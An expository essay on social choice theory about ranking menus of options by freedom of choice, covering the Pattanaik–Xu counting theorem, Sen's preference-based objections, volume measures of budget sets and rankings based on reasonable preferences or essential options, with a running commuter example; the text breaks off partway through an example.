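# Ranking Menus by Freedom of Choice and Diversity of Options

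## Menus, options and what it means to rank them

Social choice theory is the part of economics that studies how to compare social arrangements using people's preferences, welfare and opportunities. Social choice theorists and political philosophers both study when one set of options gives a person more freedom of choice than another. Economists usually judge someone's situation by what she ends up with. Anyone who thinks her other options also matter needs a method for comparing sets of options, and the available methods conflict.

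Suppose a commuter can get to work by train, in a blue car or in a red car, and the two cars differ only in colour. If either the train line closes or somebody takes away the red car, she still has two ways of getting to work. Losing the train seems to reduce her freedom more, but it is hard to say exactly why.

### Options and menus

An *option* is one of the mutually exclusive things a person can choose, and a *menu* is the set of options from which she can choose exactly one. Many economists call a menu an opportunity set. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, calls it an option set and requires the options to be feasible, mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so that the person cannot avoid ending up with one of them. If the commuter could also stay at home, then staying at home is a fourth option and belongs on the menu. The menu {train}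 therefore describes someone who has to go by train.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer doubts that menus with a single option exist, since anyone who is free to do something is also free not to do it. Gustafsson answers that the lone option need not be a free action, because other people or circumstances can force it on the person. That seems right for the purposes of the theory, which must distinguish a person stuck with the train from a person stuck with the car.

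It is harder to decide how finely to describe the options. The same choice of morning transport can be described as {train, car} or {train, blue car, red car}, so the number of options seems to depend on the description. Gustafsson raises this worry about a menu of insurance policies and suggests judging the person's situation by whichever correct description offers the most valuable freedom of choice. Most formal work takes the list of options as given.

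Freedom rankings also consider only what is on a menu, not how it came about. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) illustrate this in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field, with the example of a man who cannot become a footballer. Arguably he has lost more freedom if the state bars black people from playing than if a physical handicap stops him, yet the same option is missing from his menu in both cases. Sen calls what is on the menu the opportunity aspect of freedom, and how it came about the process aspect.

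A *freedom ranking* is a relation between menus. A ≽ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom of choice as menu B, A ∼ B means that each offers at least as much as the other, and A ≻ B means that A offers at least as much as B but not the other way round. The commuter's three options make seven possible menus: three with one option, three with two, and one with all three.

Theorists nearly always want the ranking to be *transitive*, meaning that if A offers at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Gustafsson defends this by appeal to the general logic of comparison, since "at least as tall as" and "at least as old as" are also transitive. Whether the ranking should be *complete* is more controversial. A complete ranking is one where, for any two menus, at least one offers at least as much freedom as the other. Someone very cautious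 might rank A at least as high as B only when A contains every option in B. This rule is transitive, and it ranks {train, blue car} above {train}. But it does not rank {train} against {blue car, red car}, or compare the two losses the commuter might suffer.

An *axiom* is a condition that a theorist places on the ranking because it seems reasonable given the ranking's purpose. A mild example is that adding an option never reduces freedom. A *characterization theorem* shows that exactly one ranking, or one family of rankings, satisfies a given list of axioms. Such theorems are useful for identifying the source of a disagreement, because anyone who rejects the ranking must reject at least one of the axioms.

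### Judging a menu by its best option

The standard economic approach is the *indirect-utility ranking*, which compares menus only by their best options. A ≽ B if and only if A contains some option that the chooser likes at least as much as every option in B. Suppose the commuter prefers the train to either car and slightly prefers the blue car to the red one. Then the four menus that include the train tie for first, {blue car} and {blue car, red car} tie below them, and {red car} comes last.

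David Kreps proved a theorem in 1979 that characterizes the indirect-utility ranking, and Ryan (2012) restates it in *Freedom of Opportunity*. A ranking of menus is the indirect-utility ranking for some preference ordering over single options if and only if it is complete and transitive and, whenever A ≽ B, adding all of B's options to A makes no difference, so that A ∼ A ∪ B.

The commuter weakly prefers one option to another if the menu containing only the first ranks at least as high as the menu containing only the second. Since {train} ≽ {blue car}, the axiom gives {train} ∼ {train, blue car}. By transitivity, {train, blue car} ≽ {red car}, so the axiom also gives {train, blue car} ∼ {train, blue car, red car}. Repeating this step shows that any menu ranks equally with the menu containing only its best option.

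Critics of the ranking find this unacceptable. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. In one world it is the only career open to her, while in another she picks it from a broad range of attractive careers. Under the indirect-utility ranking, she is equally well placed in both.

Gustafsson retells a starker case from Sen, in which two people starve. One has no food, while the other could eat but refuses for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second person is in the better situation overall.

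Gustafsson leaves information about the rest of the menu out of the options, so that the question about menus isn't defined away. One could object that the two people end up with different things, because the second is fasting and the first is not, and the indirect-utility ranking might then be defensible. But Gustafsson notes that the second person is fasting only because they could have eaten, so describing the option as a fast includes information about the rest of the menu.

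Still, there is a case for the indirect-utility ranking. Foster thinks it more or less follows from the economic model if the chooser has settled preferences and full control over what she picks, since she will take one option and leave the rest. A critic of the ranking therefore has to explain how options that nobody picks can have any value.

### Why want a larger menu?

There are at least three answers to why someone might want more options, and people's intuitions about particular cases often mix them up.

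The simplest reason to value a new option is that it is better than the ones a person already had. A commuter with only the two cars gains in this way when the railway opens. The indirect-utility ranking fully captures this gain, and she can welcome it without any special concern for freedom.

She may also want the car as insurance. She may prefer the train today but cannot rule out preferring to drive next month, or the trains may stop running. Barberà and colleagues mention both changing preferences and options becoming unavailable. Either possibility can make a car worth having even if she never uses it. Economists call this *preference for flexibility*. The value of flexibility still comes from results, but those results are uncertain.

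Finally, she may value choosing itself. Even if the train will always run and she knows she will always want it, she may prefer choosing it to having someone put her on it. The case of the two starving people is meant to isolate this reason, since the additional option does not lead to a better meal and a change of mind plays no part in the case.

People's liking for large menus is therefore poor evidence that they value choice for its own sake, because they may expect a better result or be hedging against a change in what they want. Even if those explanations are ruled out, there is more than one reason to value choosing. Barberà and colleagues distinguish the argument, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, that choosing develops a person's faculties from Robert Nozick's view that a person gives meaning to her life by shaping it herself. They count Mill's argument as *instrumental*, since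 it treats choice as a means to something else, and only Nozick's as a case for *intrinsic* value, or value for its own sake. Whether choice has any intrinsic value is disputed.

The different reasons lead to different rankings even in the smallest case. Let the commuter prefer the train to the red car and consider the menus {train}, {red car} and {train, red car}. Barberà and colleagues go through examples with this structure:

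- If only the result matters, {train, red car} ∼ {train} ≻ {red car}.
- If the result matters but so does freedom or flexibility, {train, red car} ≻ {train} ≻ {red car}.
- If the ranking is meant to reflect freedom of choice alone, {train, red car} ≻ {train} ∼ {red car}, because a person with one option has no choice whatever that option is.

None of the three is a mistake about the other two. They answer different questions.

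### How much freedom, and how much it is worth

The third ranking in the list illustrates a distinction found throughout the literature, between the *extent* of someone's freedom and its *value*. Barberà and colleagues credit the distinction to the philosopher Martin van Hees. One can hold that a menu offers more freedom than another but that the extra freedom is worth nothing to the person who has it. Suppose someone offers the commuter a third car, identical to the blue one except that its gearbox is faulty. Gustafsson is willing to grant that clearly worse options like this one give her more freedom of choice in some sense, but he denies that they make her freedom of choice more valuable.

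The distinction between how much freedom of choice a menu offers and how good it is to face that menu affects which axioms are plausible. It seems nearly undeniable that {train} and {red car} offer the same amount of freedom, but they are not equally good menus for someone who dislikes driving. Some disputes in the field are probably less deep than they look, because one side is talking about how much freedom there is and the other about what it is good for. But people who agree that they are measuring the extent of freedom can still disagree about whether a second car adds as much as a train.

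Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe positions on value ranging from what they call the instrumental extreme, where only the best option on a menu counts, to the intrinsic extreme, where the richness of the choice matters as well. They think a person who doesn't value choice can reasonably be indifferent to having a worse option added to her menu, while a person who does can reasonably prefer the larger menu. This is sensible, but it makes the ranking depend on the person's attitude to freedom as well as her attitude to the options.

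### Varied menus and varied results

A varied menu does not guarantee varied results, because everyone may pick the same option. If four commuters all face {train, blue car, red car} and all take the train, their journeys are identical even though each menu still has three options. Conversely, an official could assign each commuter a different one of the train, the blue car, the red car and a bus. Their journeys would all differ, but none of them would have any freedom of choice.

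Gaballo and Savaglio (2013), in *On Revealed Diversity*, measure the diversity of what people choose rather than of the menus they choose from. They score each person's choice by how many people in the group chose something else. If three commuters take the train and the fourth drives a car, the driver's choice scores 3 and each of the others scores 1. If the driver switches to the train, every score falls to 0, although no menu has changed. To compare groups, they average over the individual choices in a way that includes Shannon entropy as a special case. Shannon entropy is a standard index of diversity that is zero when everyone chooses the same thing and rises as the choices spread out.

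The scores depend only on what people ended up doing, so they would be the same if an official had assigned the journeys. Gaballo and Savaglio deal with this by treating freedom of choice as a precondition and applying their measure only to free societies. This is reasonable, but it means the measure cannot replace a ranking of menus. It also does not help with the two cars, because it counts a blue car and a red car as different choices, just as it does a car and a train.

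One traditional defence of freedom, which Barberà and colleagues trace to Mill, holds that a diverse society is good in itself and that letting people choose is an effective way to produce one. This argument assumes that people with varied menus will choose differently from one another. Where tastes are alike or one option is plainly best, they won't, and the case for varied menus has to rest on something else.

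### Where the question came from

According to Barberà and colleagues, the earliest axiomatic work on ranking menus by freedom is a 1982 paper by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden. Jones and Sugden proposed, among other things, that all menus with a single option should rank equally. The paper went largely unnoticed by the economists who took up the subject nearly a decade later and arrived at many of the same ideas.

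Those economists drew more directly on the work of Amartya Sen. From 1980 onwards Sen argued that we should judge well-being by looking at *capabilities*, the real freedoms people have to do and be things they have reason to value. A person's capability set contains the different lives she could lead, and she leads only one of them, so it is a menu in the sense used here. As Foster observes, the main practical difficulty is measuring how much choice such a set contains. Sen contributed to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, but this index measures what people have achieved and does not cover the other lives they could have led.

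In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) examined how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, citing Sen's lectures on the standard of living and his 1988 article on freedom of choice. Their result was awkward because three plausible axioms together imply that menus must be ranked only by their number of options, a principle they themselves called naive.

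## Counting options: the Pattanaik–Xu theorem

Pattanaik and Xu needed only eight pages and three axioms. Let X be a finite list of options, and let ≽ be a ranking of the menus drawn from it. The ranking must be transitive, and every menu must offer at least as much freedom as itself. In the compact form that Ryan uses, the axioms are:

- *No-choice indifference*: {x} ∼ {y} for all options x and y.
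- *Strict monotonicity*: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different options.
- *Independence*: if option z is on neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}.

A ranking satisfies all three if and only if it is the *cardinality ranking*, on which A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

Each axiom has some appeal. A commuter with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is, and adding a second option gives her a choice. And if one menu offers more freedom than another, adding the same new option to both seems to give no reason to change their ranking.

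Pattanaik and Xu do not assume the ranking is complete. A cautious theorist might prefer not to compare {train} with {blue car, red car}, but if she accepts the three axioms, she has to rank the two cars higher.

### The proof

Counting satisfies the axioms because all single-option menus have the same number of options, a two-option menu has more options than a single-option menu, and adding a new option to two menus raises both counts by one. The harder part of the proof is showing that no other ranking satisfies them.

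The proof starts with menus of equal size. No-choice indifference gives {train} ∼ {blue car}. The red car is on neither menu, so independence gives {train, red car} ∼ {blue car, red car}. The commuter can therefore keep the red car and swap the train for the blue car without changing her freedom.

The same reasoning works for any swap. Suppose a menu contains option a but not option b, and let C be the rest of the menu. We start from {a} ∼ {b} and add the options in C to both sides, one at a time. None of them is already on either menu, so independence preserves the tie at each step, giving C ∪ {a} ∼ C ∪ {b}. If two menus are the same size, each contains the same number of options that the other lacks, so a series of swaps turns the first into the second. For example, {a, b} becomes {c, b} and then {c, d}. Each menu in the series ties with the next, so by transitivity the first ties with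 the last.

For menus of unequal size, the first step is to show that adding an option to any menu strictly increases freedom. Let A be a menu, a one of its options, and z an option not in A. Strict monotonicity gives {a, z} ≻ {a}. The remaining options in A can then be added to both sides, one at a time. Independence preserves strict rankings as well as ties because it works in both directions. If the smaller menu ranked at least as high after an addition, removing the added option would show that it ranked at least as high before. So A ∪ {z} ≻ A. This property, *strong monotonicity*, therefore follows from the axioms and does not have to be assumed.

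Finally, suppose that A has more options than B. Let A′ be a subset of A with as many options as B. Then A′ ∼ B, because menus of equal size tie. Adding the missing options back one at a time strictly increases freedom at each step, so A ≻ A′. By transitivity, A ≻ B. One menu therefore offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it has at least as many options, which is the cardinality ranking.

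Foster suggests another way to see why the result is a sum, which is to write each menu as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every option it contains. Independence then becomes a separability axiom, the kind economists use to show that an overall evaluation is the sum of separate contributions. No-choice indifference makes the contributions equal and strict monotonicity makes them positive, so the sum ranks menus by their number of options.

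### Dropping one axiom at a time

The theorem needs all three axioms, since for each of them there is a ranking that violates it and satisfies the other two.

Without no-choice indifference, options can have different weights. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, gives every option a positive weight and ranks menus by their total. If the train has a weight of 3 and each car a weight of 1, {train} ranks above {blue car, red car}, by 3 to 2. Strict monotonicity holds because a new option always increases a menu's total, and independence holds because adding the same new option to two menus increases both totals equally. No-choice indifference fails because {train} ranks above {red car}.

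Klemisch-Ahlert wants unequal weights because one option might guarantee a person adequate food and the basic liberties, while another involves starvation and severe restrictions on those liberties. She doubts that the two should count equally in an assessment of freedom, even when each is the only option on its menu. But she also shows that when the weights are free to vary, the resulting rankings all agree only on comparisons where one menu contains the other. Nearly everything else in the theorem therefore depends on no-choice indifference.

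Universal indifference, on which all menus offer the same freedom, is the obvious ranking that violates only strict monotonicity. Foster proves that if we weaken strict monotonicity to require only that a second option never reduces freedom, the only possible rankings are universal indifference and counting. The strict version therefore excludes only one more ranking than the weaker one, universal indifference. Dropping monotonicity altogether also allows reverse counting, on which fewer options always mean more freedom.

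One ranking that violates only independence treats all menus with two or more options as tied and places them above all menus with a single option. Someone might rank menus this way if she thinks all that matters is whether a person has any choice. This ranking places {train, blue car} above {train}. If we add the red car to both, they tie, but independence requires the first menu to stay ahead.

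This ranking belongs to a family of rankings that count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. Foster arrives at the family by splitting independence into two halves. The *adding half* is the condition that if A ≽ B, then A still offers at least as much as B after both gain the same new option. The *removing half* is the converse. Foster rejects the removing half as too demanding, since an outstanding new option might make two previously unequal menus equal. He proves that the rankings in this family are the only ones that satisfy the adding half, no-choice indifference and the weaker form of monotonicity. A ceiling of one makes all menus tie, a ceiling of two gives the ranking described above, and a ceiling equal to the number of options in X gives ordinary counting.

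Foster concludes that no-choice indifference is the main source of the theorem. Even after he weakens both of the other axioms, the ranking still can't depend on what the options are. He thinks defenders of no-choice indifference should explain why information about a person's preferences should be ignored when it is available.

This diagnosis is right for judging how good a menu is. It is less convincing for measuring how much freedom a menu offers, where no-choice indifference is the hardest of the three axioms to give up. Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom instead.

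### The train and the cars

Their example is the first step of the proof. In van Hees's retelling (*Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, 2004), {train} and {blue car} offer equal freedom, so independence implies that {train, red car} offers as much freedom as {blue car, red car}. Yet {blue car, red car} seems to offer less, since the two cars differ only in colour.

The problem with independence is that how much an option adds can depend on what is already on the menu. The red car gives someone with only a train a new way to travel, but it gives someone with only a blue car little more than a different colour. In a passage that Klemisch-Ahlert quotes, Pattanaik and Xu say that the major failure of independence is that it ignores how close or similar the options are.

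The way the two axioms combine is also a problem. {train} and {blue car} tie because neither offers any choice. Once the red car is added to each, both menus offer a choice, so this reason no longer applies, and no obvious reason remains to think that they offer equally much. Independence still requires them to tie.

Foster's weaker axiom faces the same difficulty, because the example uses only the adding half of independence. Given {blue car} ≽ {train}, that half implies {blue car, red car} ≽ {train, red car}, the judgement that seems wrong. Foster describes the adding half as fundamental to the notion of freedom, but the example suggests that it is plausible only when the new option differs equally from what is already on each menu.

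Giving options unequal weights doesn't solve the problem either, because each option is weighted separately and similarity is a relation between options. With a weight of 3 for the train and 1 for each car, {train, red car} beats {blue car, red car} by 4 to 2. But suppose a second, almost identical train runs on the same line. It should presumably also have a weight of 3, so the two trains together score 6 and beat a train and a car, which score 4.

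One can still defend counting when little is known about the options. Foster reads the theorem partly in this way. If we know only that the options are different, we can do little except count them, perhaps up to a ceiling. The commuter's case is then one where we know more. To identify what counting assumes, van Hees considers weaker versions of independence that let the effect of a new option depend on how dissimilar it is to the menu. He shows that counting satisfies them only if all pairs of different options are equally dissimilar.

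A bolder defence is to accept the tie. Van Hees notes that the philosopher Ian Carter denies that the diversity of a person's options affects how free she is. Someone who agrees with Carter could say that losing the train is worse for the commuter than losing a car, but takes away no more freedom. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it must explain away a strong intuition about the example.

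### A kind of impossibility result

Van Hees reports that Pattanaik and Xu regarded their theorem as "a sort of impossibility theorem". An impossibility theorem shows that no ranking satisfies all of a given set of conditions, so theirs is not literally one, since counting satisfies all three axioms. But it leads to one if we add a fourth condition, that {train, red car} offers more freedom than {blue car, red car}. Counting is the only transitive ranking that satisfies the three axioms, and it ranks these two menus equally, so no transitive ranking satisfies all four conditions.

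Anyone who finds the fourth condition obvious must therefore give up transitivity or one of the axioms. Pattanaik and Xu would drop independence and let similarity between options matter. Amartya Sen thought the mistake was trying to measure freedom without considering preferences. All three took the theorem as a reason to look for something better than counting, which is presumably why Pattanaik and Xu were content to publish a characterization of a ranking they thought naive.

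### Copies and descriptions

Strong monotonicity also has the awkward consequence that every new option increases freedom, however closely it resembles an existing one. If freedom is measured by counting options, a commuter who can choose among ten cars in slightly different shades of grey has more freedom than one who can choose among a train, a bus, a bicycle and a car. Replacing the second commuter's train with two more cars in other shades would also count as increasing their freedom.

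Another shade of grey may add something, since some people care about the colour of their car. But it is hard to believe that it adds enough to make up for losing the railway, and the theorem's ranking counts every option equally.

Counting also makes the ranking depend on how finely one describes the options. The menu {car} ties with {train}, but it ranks above {train} if one describes it as {blue car, red car}.

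Describing the options more finely leaves the ranking unchanged if every option splits into the same number of finer ones, since all the totals then grow by the same factor. But options usually split unevenly, and the ranking can then change. Van Hees mentions, for a different purpose, a set of holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks. Suppose that one traveller can stay in Greece for any length of time in that range, while another can spend exactly one week in any of five countries. If we count in whole weeks, the first has four options and the second has five, so the second has more freedom. If we count in whole days, the first has 22 options, from 7 to 28 days, while the second still has five, so the ranking reverses.

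The theorem does not determine which description to use. Its three axioms apply to any starting list X, so they lead to counting whether the list is coarse or fine, and the two resulting rankings compare the two travellers differently.

Using the finest available description doesn't solve the problem. There may be no finest description, since one can divide a day into hours and an hour into minutes, and details that hardly anyone cares about would dominate the count. Gustafsson suggests choosing the correct description that offers the most valuable freedom of choice, but if value simply increases with the number of options, this again favours ever finer descriptions.

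The second reply is to treat options as separate only when the difference between them matters. This is much more sensible, and it is probably how people ordinarily count options. Few people would say that someone has 22 holidays to choose from because she can come home on 22 different days. But deciding which differences matter requires a judgement about similarity or importance. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms contain no such judgement, so whoever lists the options has to make it beforehand. Counting's apparent neutrality is therefore somewhat misleading, because the most contentious decisions come before the counting starts.

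### Infinite menus

Counting also fails for infinite menus. The proof builds menus one option at a time, so it covers only finite ones. The list X can be infinite, as in van Hees's version, as long as each menu is finite.

Suppose one commuter can leave home at any moment between 7:00 and 8:00, and another at any moment between 7:00 and 7:05. The first seems to have more freedom, and her menu contains every option on the other. But both menus are infinite, and each departure t minutes after 7:00 on the short menu can be paired with the departure 12t minutes after 7:00 on the long one, with none left over. The menus therefore have equally many options in the standard mathematical sense, so counting options ranks them equally.

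Economists can't easily set such cases aside, because they usually represent a consumer's menu as a *budget set*, which contains all the combinations of goods she can afford. If she can buy goods in any quantity, including fractions, this set is infinite. When her income doubles, she can afford everything she could before and much more, but the number of options, in the mathematical sense, is the same. A measure of freedom that doesn't change when a person's income doubles is of little use in economics.

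Pattanaik and Xu returned to the problem a decade after their theorem, in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic environments* (2000). Each option here is a bundle of non-negative quantities of n goods, or a point in n-dimensional space. The menus are the non-empty *compact* sets of these points, meaning those that are bounded and include their own boundaries. A budget set is compact if all prices are positive.

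They propose several axioms for these menus and show that different combinations lead to different types of real-valued function. Such a function gives each menu a number, and a higher number means more freedom. This result is less tidy than the one from 1990, when one set of axioms led to one ranking, but it lets a theorist compare infinite menus without counting their options. She has to decide which axioms to adopt.

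An obvious substitute for the number of options is the volume of the menu. *On ranking linear budget sets in terms of freedom of choice* (Xu 2004) characterizes the ranking of ordinary budget sets by volume, using the axioms of symmetry, monotonicity and invariance of scaling effects. With two goods at prices p and q and income m, the budget set is a triangle with area m²/(2pq). Doubling the consumer's income quadruples the area, so by this measure she has more freedom.

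Under the formula, halving the price of either bread or caviar doubles the area. Volume therefore has some of the same trouble as counting, because it treats the goods alike, much as counting treats the options alike.

It does solve one problem of description, because measuring bread in kilograms instead of grams shrinks all the areas by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. But splitting a good into two can reverse the ranking. Suppose the consumer has an income of 10 in each of two towns. In the first, bread costs 1 and coffee costs 5, and in the second both cost 2. The areas are 10 and 12.5, so the second town offers more freedom. Now treat brown and white bread as separate goods with the same price. The budget sets become three-dimensional, and their volume is the cube of income divided by six times the product of the three prices. This gives about 33 for the first town and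 21 for the second, so the first town now offers more freedom, although neither the consumer's income nor any price has changed.

Volume also fails to distinguish between menus that have zero volume. Any finite set of bundles has zero volume, so a menu with two bundles ties with a menu that has only one, contrary to strict monotonicity. The same problem arises if a rationing rule requires the consumer to buy exactly one kilogram of bread and lets her choose only the amount of coffee. With two goods, her menu is then a line segment, which has zero area however long it is.

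Vannucci and Savaglio (2009), in *On the Volume-Ranking of Opportunity Sets in Economic Environments*, extend the characterization from ordinary budget sets to any menu made up of finitely many compact convex pieces. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Their menus therefore include budget sets with bends or dents, which arise when prices vary with the quantity bought. They think only quite unusual conditions justify using volume as a measure of freedom, and they suggest this may help explain why welfare economists have so conspicuously ignored it.

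## Whether freedom depends on what the chooser wants

Sen thinks that Pattanaik and Xu's theorem goes wrong by leaving out preferences. In an example that Foster adapts from Sen, one menu contains three options that the chooser regards as great, terrific and wonderful, while another contains three that she regards as bad, awful and dismal. The menus are the same size, so the cardinality ranking treats them as equal. Sen denies that three dreadful options can offer as much freedom as three excellent ones.

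Sen's objection applies to the axioms as well as the conclusion. He imagines going home from the office in two situations, one where he may hop on one leg but not walk, and another where he may walk but not hop. No-choice indifference ranks the two equally, but Sen thinks it absurd to say that he has the same effective freedom in both. The example also counts against strict monotonicity, which implies that someone who can walk home becomes freer when he gets permission to hop.

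If Sen is right, we can't rank menus by freedom without knowing something about what people want. But we still have to decide whose preferences matter and how to combine them with the number of options.

### Adding the chooser's own preferences

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, use both the chooser's own preferences and the size of the menu. Let the commuter again prefer the train to the blue car and the blue car to the red one, and compare {train} with {blue car, red car}. They characterize several rankings, including these:

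- The *utility-first* ranking compares the best options and uses size only to break ties. It places {train} higher.
- The *size-first* ranking compares the number of options and uses the best option only to break ties. It places {blue car, red car} higher.
- The *dominance* ranking places A at least as high as B only if A has at least as many options and its best option is at least as good. It does not rank these two menus.

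All three rankings place {train, red car} above {train}, because the best option is the same and the first menu has more options. They also place the three excellent options above the three dreadful ones. But if we add a fourth dreadful option, the size-first ranking places the dreadful options higher, so it doesn't really answer Sen's objection.

The axioms behind the utility-first and size-first rankings overlap a good deal and differ mainly on small menus. One axiom for the utility-first ranking requires the best option on a menu, alone, to rank above all the others together. An axiom for the size-first ranking requires any two options together to rank above any single option, even one the chooser prefers to both. Neither axiom seems right as a general rule, and it is tempting to let quality and quantity trade off against each other.

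Foster shows that this has problems too. He scores each option by counting the options, including itself, that the chooser likes no better than it, and then averages the score of a menu's best option with the menu's size. Suppose A has three options and a best score of 7, while B has four options and a best score of 5. A leads by 5 to 4.5. Adding a new option with a score of 8 to both menus raises A's average to 6 and B's to 6.5, so B now leads. The new option is the best on both menus, so only B's advantage in size remains. This reversal violates even the half of independence that concerns adding options.

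Under Sen's own proposal, from 1991, menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if we can pair every option in B with a different option in A that the chooser likes at least as much. The three excellent options pass this test against the dreadful ones. Suppose the commuter can also walk to work, which she likes least of all. The dominance ranking places {train, walking} above {blue car, red car}, since the menus are the same size and the train is the best option. Sen's ranking leaves the two menus unranked, because the train is better than either car but walking is worse. Foster reports that with five options and no ties in preference, Sen's ranking leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided, against about 10% for the dominance ranking.

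These rankings also leave open the question of why unchosen options should matter. Foster thinks that, without an answer, they look ad hoc.

### Gravel's difficulty

Nicolas Gravel found another obstacle to combining freedom with preference satisfaction. He ranks pairs, each consisting of a menu and the option chosen from it, rather than menus alone. He can therefore distinguish a commuter who takes the train because she has to from one who could have driven. Gravel proved that, given a particular understanding of freedom and some additional conditions, axioms that give weight to both freedom and preference are incompatible.

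His result depends on the assumption that one menu offers more freedom than another only if it contains all of the other's options and at least one more. A simple example, which isn't Gravel's proof, shows how this can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the commuter takes the train whenever she can. Suppose also that, when she takes the same option from two menus, she is better off with the menu that offers more freedom, and equally well off if neither does. Neither {train, bus} nor {train, blue car} contains the other, so she is equally well off with either. For the same reason, she is equally well off with {train, bus} and {train, blue car, red car}. By transitivity, she should be equally well off with the two menus that include the blue car. But the larger of these contains the smaller, so it offers more freedom and she must be better off with it.

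We can avoid the problem in the example fairly easily, either by calling menus incomparable, rather than equal, when neither contains the other, or by counting options, which ranks {train, bus} below the three-option menu. Gravel's assumption is also hard to accept, because it implies that a choice of twenty careers never offers more freedom than a single career that is not among them. His difficulty is therefore limited in scope, though it does affect anyone who thinks containment is the only sound basis for comparing freedom.

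### What a reasonable person might choose

One answer to Foster's question is that an unchosen option matters if somebody could sensibly have chosen it. Jones and Sugden (1982) developed this idea, starting with a list of the preference orderings that a reasonable person in the chooser's position might have. The list need not include the chooser's own ordering. An option is *significant* on a menu if at least one ordering on the list ranks it above every other option on the menu. For example, only walking is significant on the menu {walking, hopping}.

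Jones and Sugden then consider three principles: no-choice indifference, that adding a significant option increases freedom, and that adding an insignificant option makes no difference. No transitive ranking satisfies all three if there are two options that every reasonable person ranks the same way, although the principles seem natural together. If every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, adding walking to {hopping} increases freedom, so {walking, hopping} ≻ {hopping}. Adding hopping to {walking} makes no difference, so {walking, hopping} ∼ {walking}. By transitivity, {walking} ≻ {hopping}, which contradicts no-choice indifference.

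Sugden argues that the principle about significant options is inappropriate if freedom matters because choosing exercises a person's faculties. Someone choosing among three finely balanced options may have to think hard. If we add a fourth that is obviously better, there may be nothing left to think about.

*On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu 1998) returns to counting options, but only those that a reasonable person might choose. Its simpler rule counts the options on each menu that are best according to at least one reasonable ordering. If every reasonable ordering ranks walking above hopping, adding hopping to {walking} makes no difference, but {walking} and {hopping} still tie because each menu's only option counts as its best.

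This rule fails Sen's test. Suppose reasonable people all prefer each excellent option to each dreadful one but may disagree about the order within each group. Then every option is some reasonable person's first choice on its own menu, so the two menus tie at 3 to 3. Adding one excellent option to the dreadful menu lowers its total from 3 to 1, because no reasonable person would then choose anything else. This drop fits Sugden's point about exercising one's faculties, but it conflicts with the mild axiom that adding an option never reduces freedom.

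Pattanaik and Xu's stricter rule deals with both cases. When comparing A with B, it also leaves out any option in A for which every reasonable person could find something better in B, and vice versa. The excellent menu now wins by 3 to 0, and the dreadful menu gains from the additional option. But the rule violates no-choice indifference, since {walking} beats {hopping} by 1 to 0.

Both rules depend heavily on which orderings count as reasonable. If every ordering is reasonable, every option is best under some ordering, and both rules reduce to the cardinality ranking. If only one ordering is reasonable, and it has no ties, the stricter rule becomes the indirect-utility ranking. A theorist could therefore defend almost any position between these extremes by changing which orderings count as reasonable.

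There is little agreement about which preferences count as reasonable. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, distinguishes two approaches. Substantive accounts may appeal to an objective standard, to the preferences of other people in society, or to preferences the person might later have. Constanze Binder's procedural account starts with the person's own values or identities. It places one option above another only when the first ranks lower under none of them, and treats any complete ordering that respects these judgements as reasonable. This avoids an argument about what people should want. But the person has to know how the options rank under each of her values, and anyone measuring her freedom has to find this out.

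The approach also doesn't solve the problem of the train and the two cars. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, observe that theorists who use it typically judge a menu's freedom only by the options that are best on some reasonable ordering. Some reasonable people prefer red cars and others prefer blue ones, so both cars count, and {blue car, red car} still ties with {train, red car}.

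### Essential options

Clemens Puppe started with the freedom ranking itself, so he did not need a list of reasonable orderings. In a 1996 paper he called an option *essential* on a menu if removing it would reduce freedom, and he required every menu to have at least one essential option. This leaves open what makes an option essential. It might be the favourite of some reasonable person. Alternatively, if the chooser can judge only whether each option is at least as good as her present situation, the essential options could be those that are, or all of them if none is.

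Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, use this idea to compare any two menus. They pool the options of A and B, find the set E(A ∪ B) of essential options in the pool, and rank A at least as high as B (A ≽ B) if and only if A contains at least as many of these essential options as B does. In Sen's example, only the excellent options are essential in the pool, so the menu containing them ranks higher, by 3 to 0.

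This ranking becomes the cardinality ranking if every option is essential on every menu. It becomes the indirect-utility ranking if each menu has exactly one essential option and that option stays essential when we remove others. Puppe and Xu keep a limited form of no-choice indifference, which applies to {x} and {y} only when both options are essential on {x, y}.

Pooling the options can lead to a different result from Pattanaik and Xu's stricter rule, even with the same reasonable orderings. Puppe and Xu compare A = {x, y, z} with B = {a, b} when there are four reasonable orderings:

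| Ordering | From best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, a, b, y, z |
| 2 | x, y, z, b, a |
| 3 | a, z, y, b, x |
| 4 | b, y, x, z, a |

Under the stricter rule all five options count, so A wins by 3 to 2. For example, y counts because it is the best option in A on the fourth ordering and beats everything in B on the second. On Puppe and Xu's ranking, an option counts only if it is the best of all five on some ordering. Only x, a and b meet that condition, so B wins by 2 to 1. Here y doesn't count because it would have to beat x and the options in B on the same ordering.

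The more serious problem is that Puppe and Xu's ranking can go round in a circle. They show this with an abstract example, which we can translate into means of transport. Suppose the train is faster and cheaper than any of three buses, so that no reasonable person would take a bus if she could take the train. Reasonable people may otherwise disagree in any way about the train, the buses, a bicycle and a car. Then:

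- The three buses beat {bicycle, car} by 3 to 2, since all five options are essential.
- {bicycle, car} beats {train} by 2 to 1, since all three options are essential.
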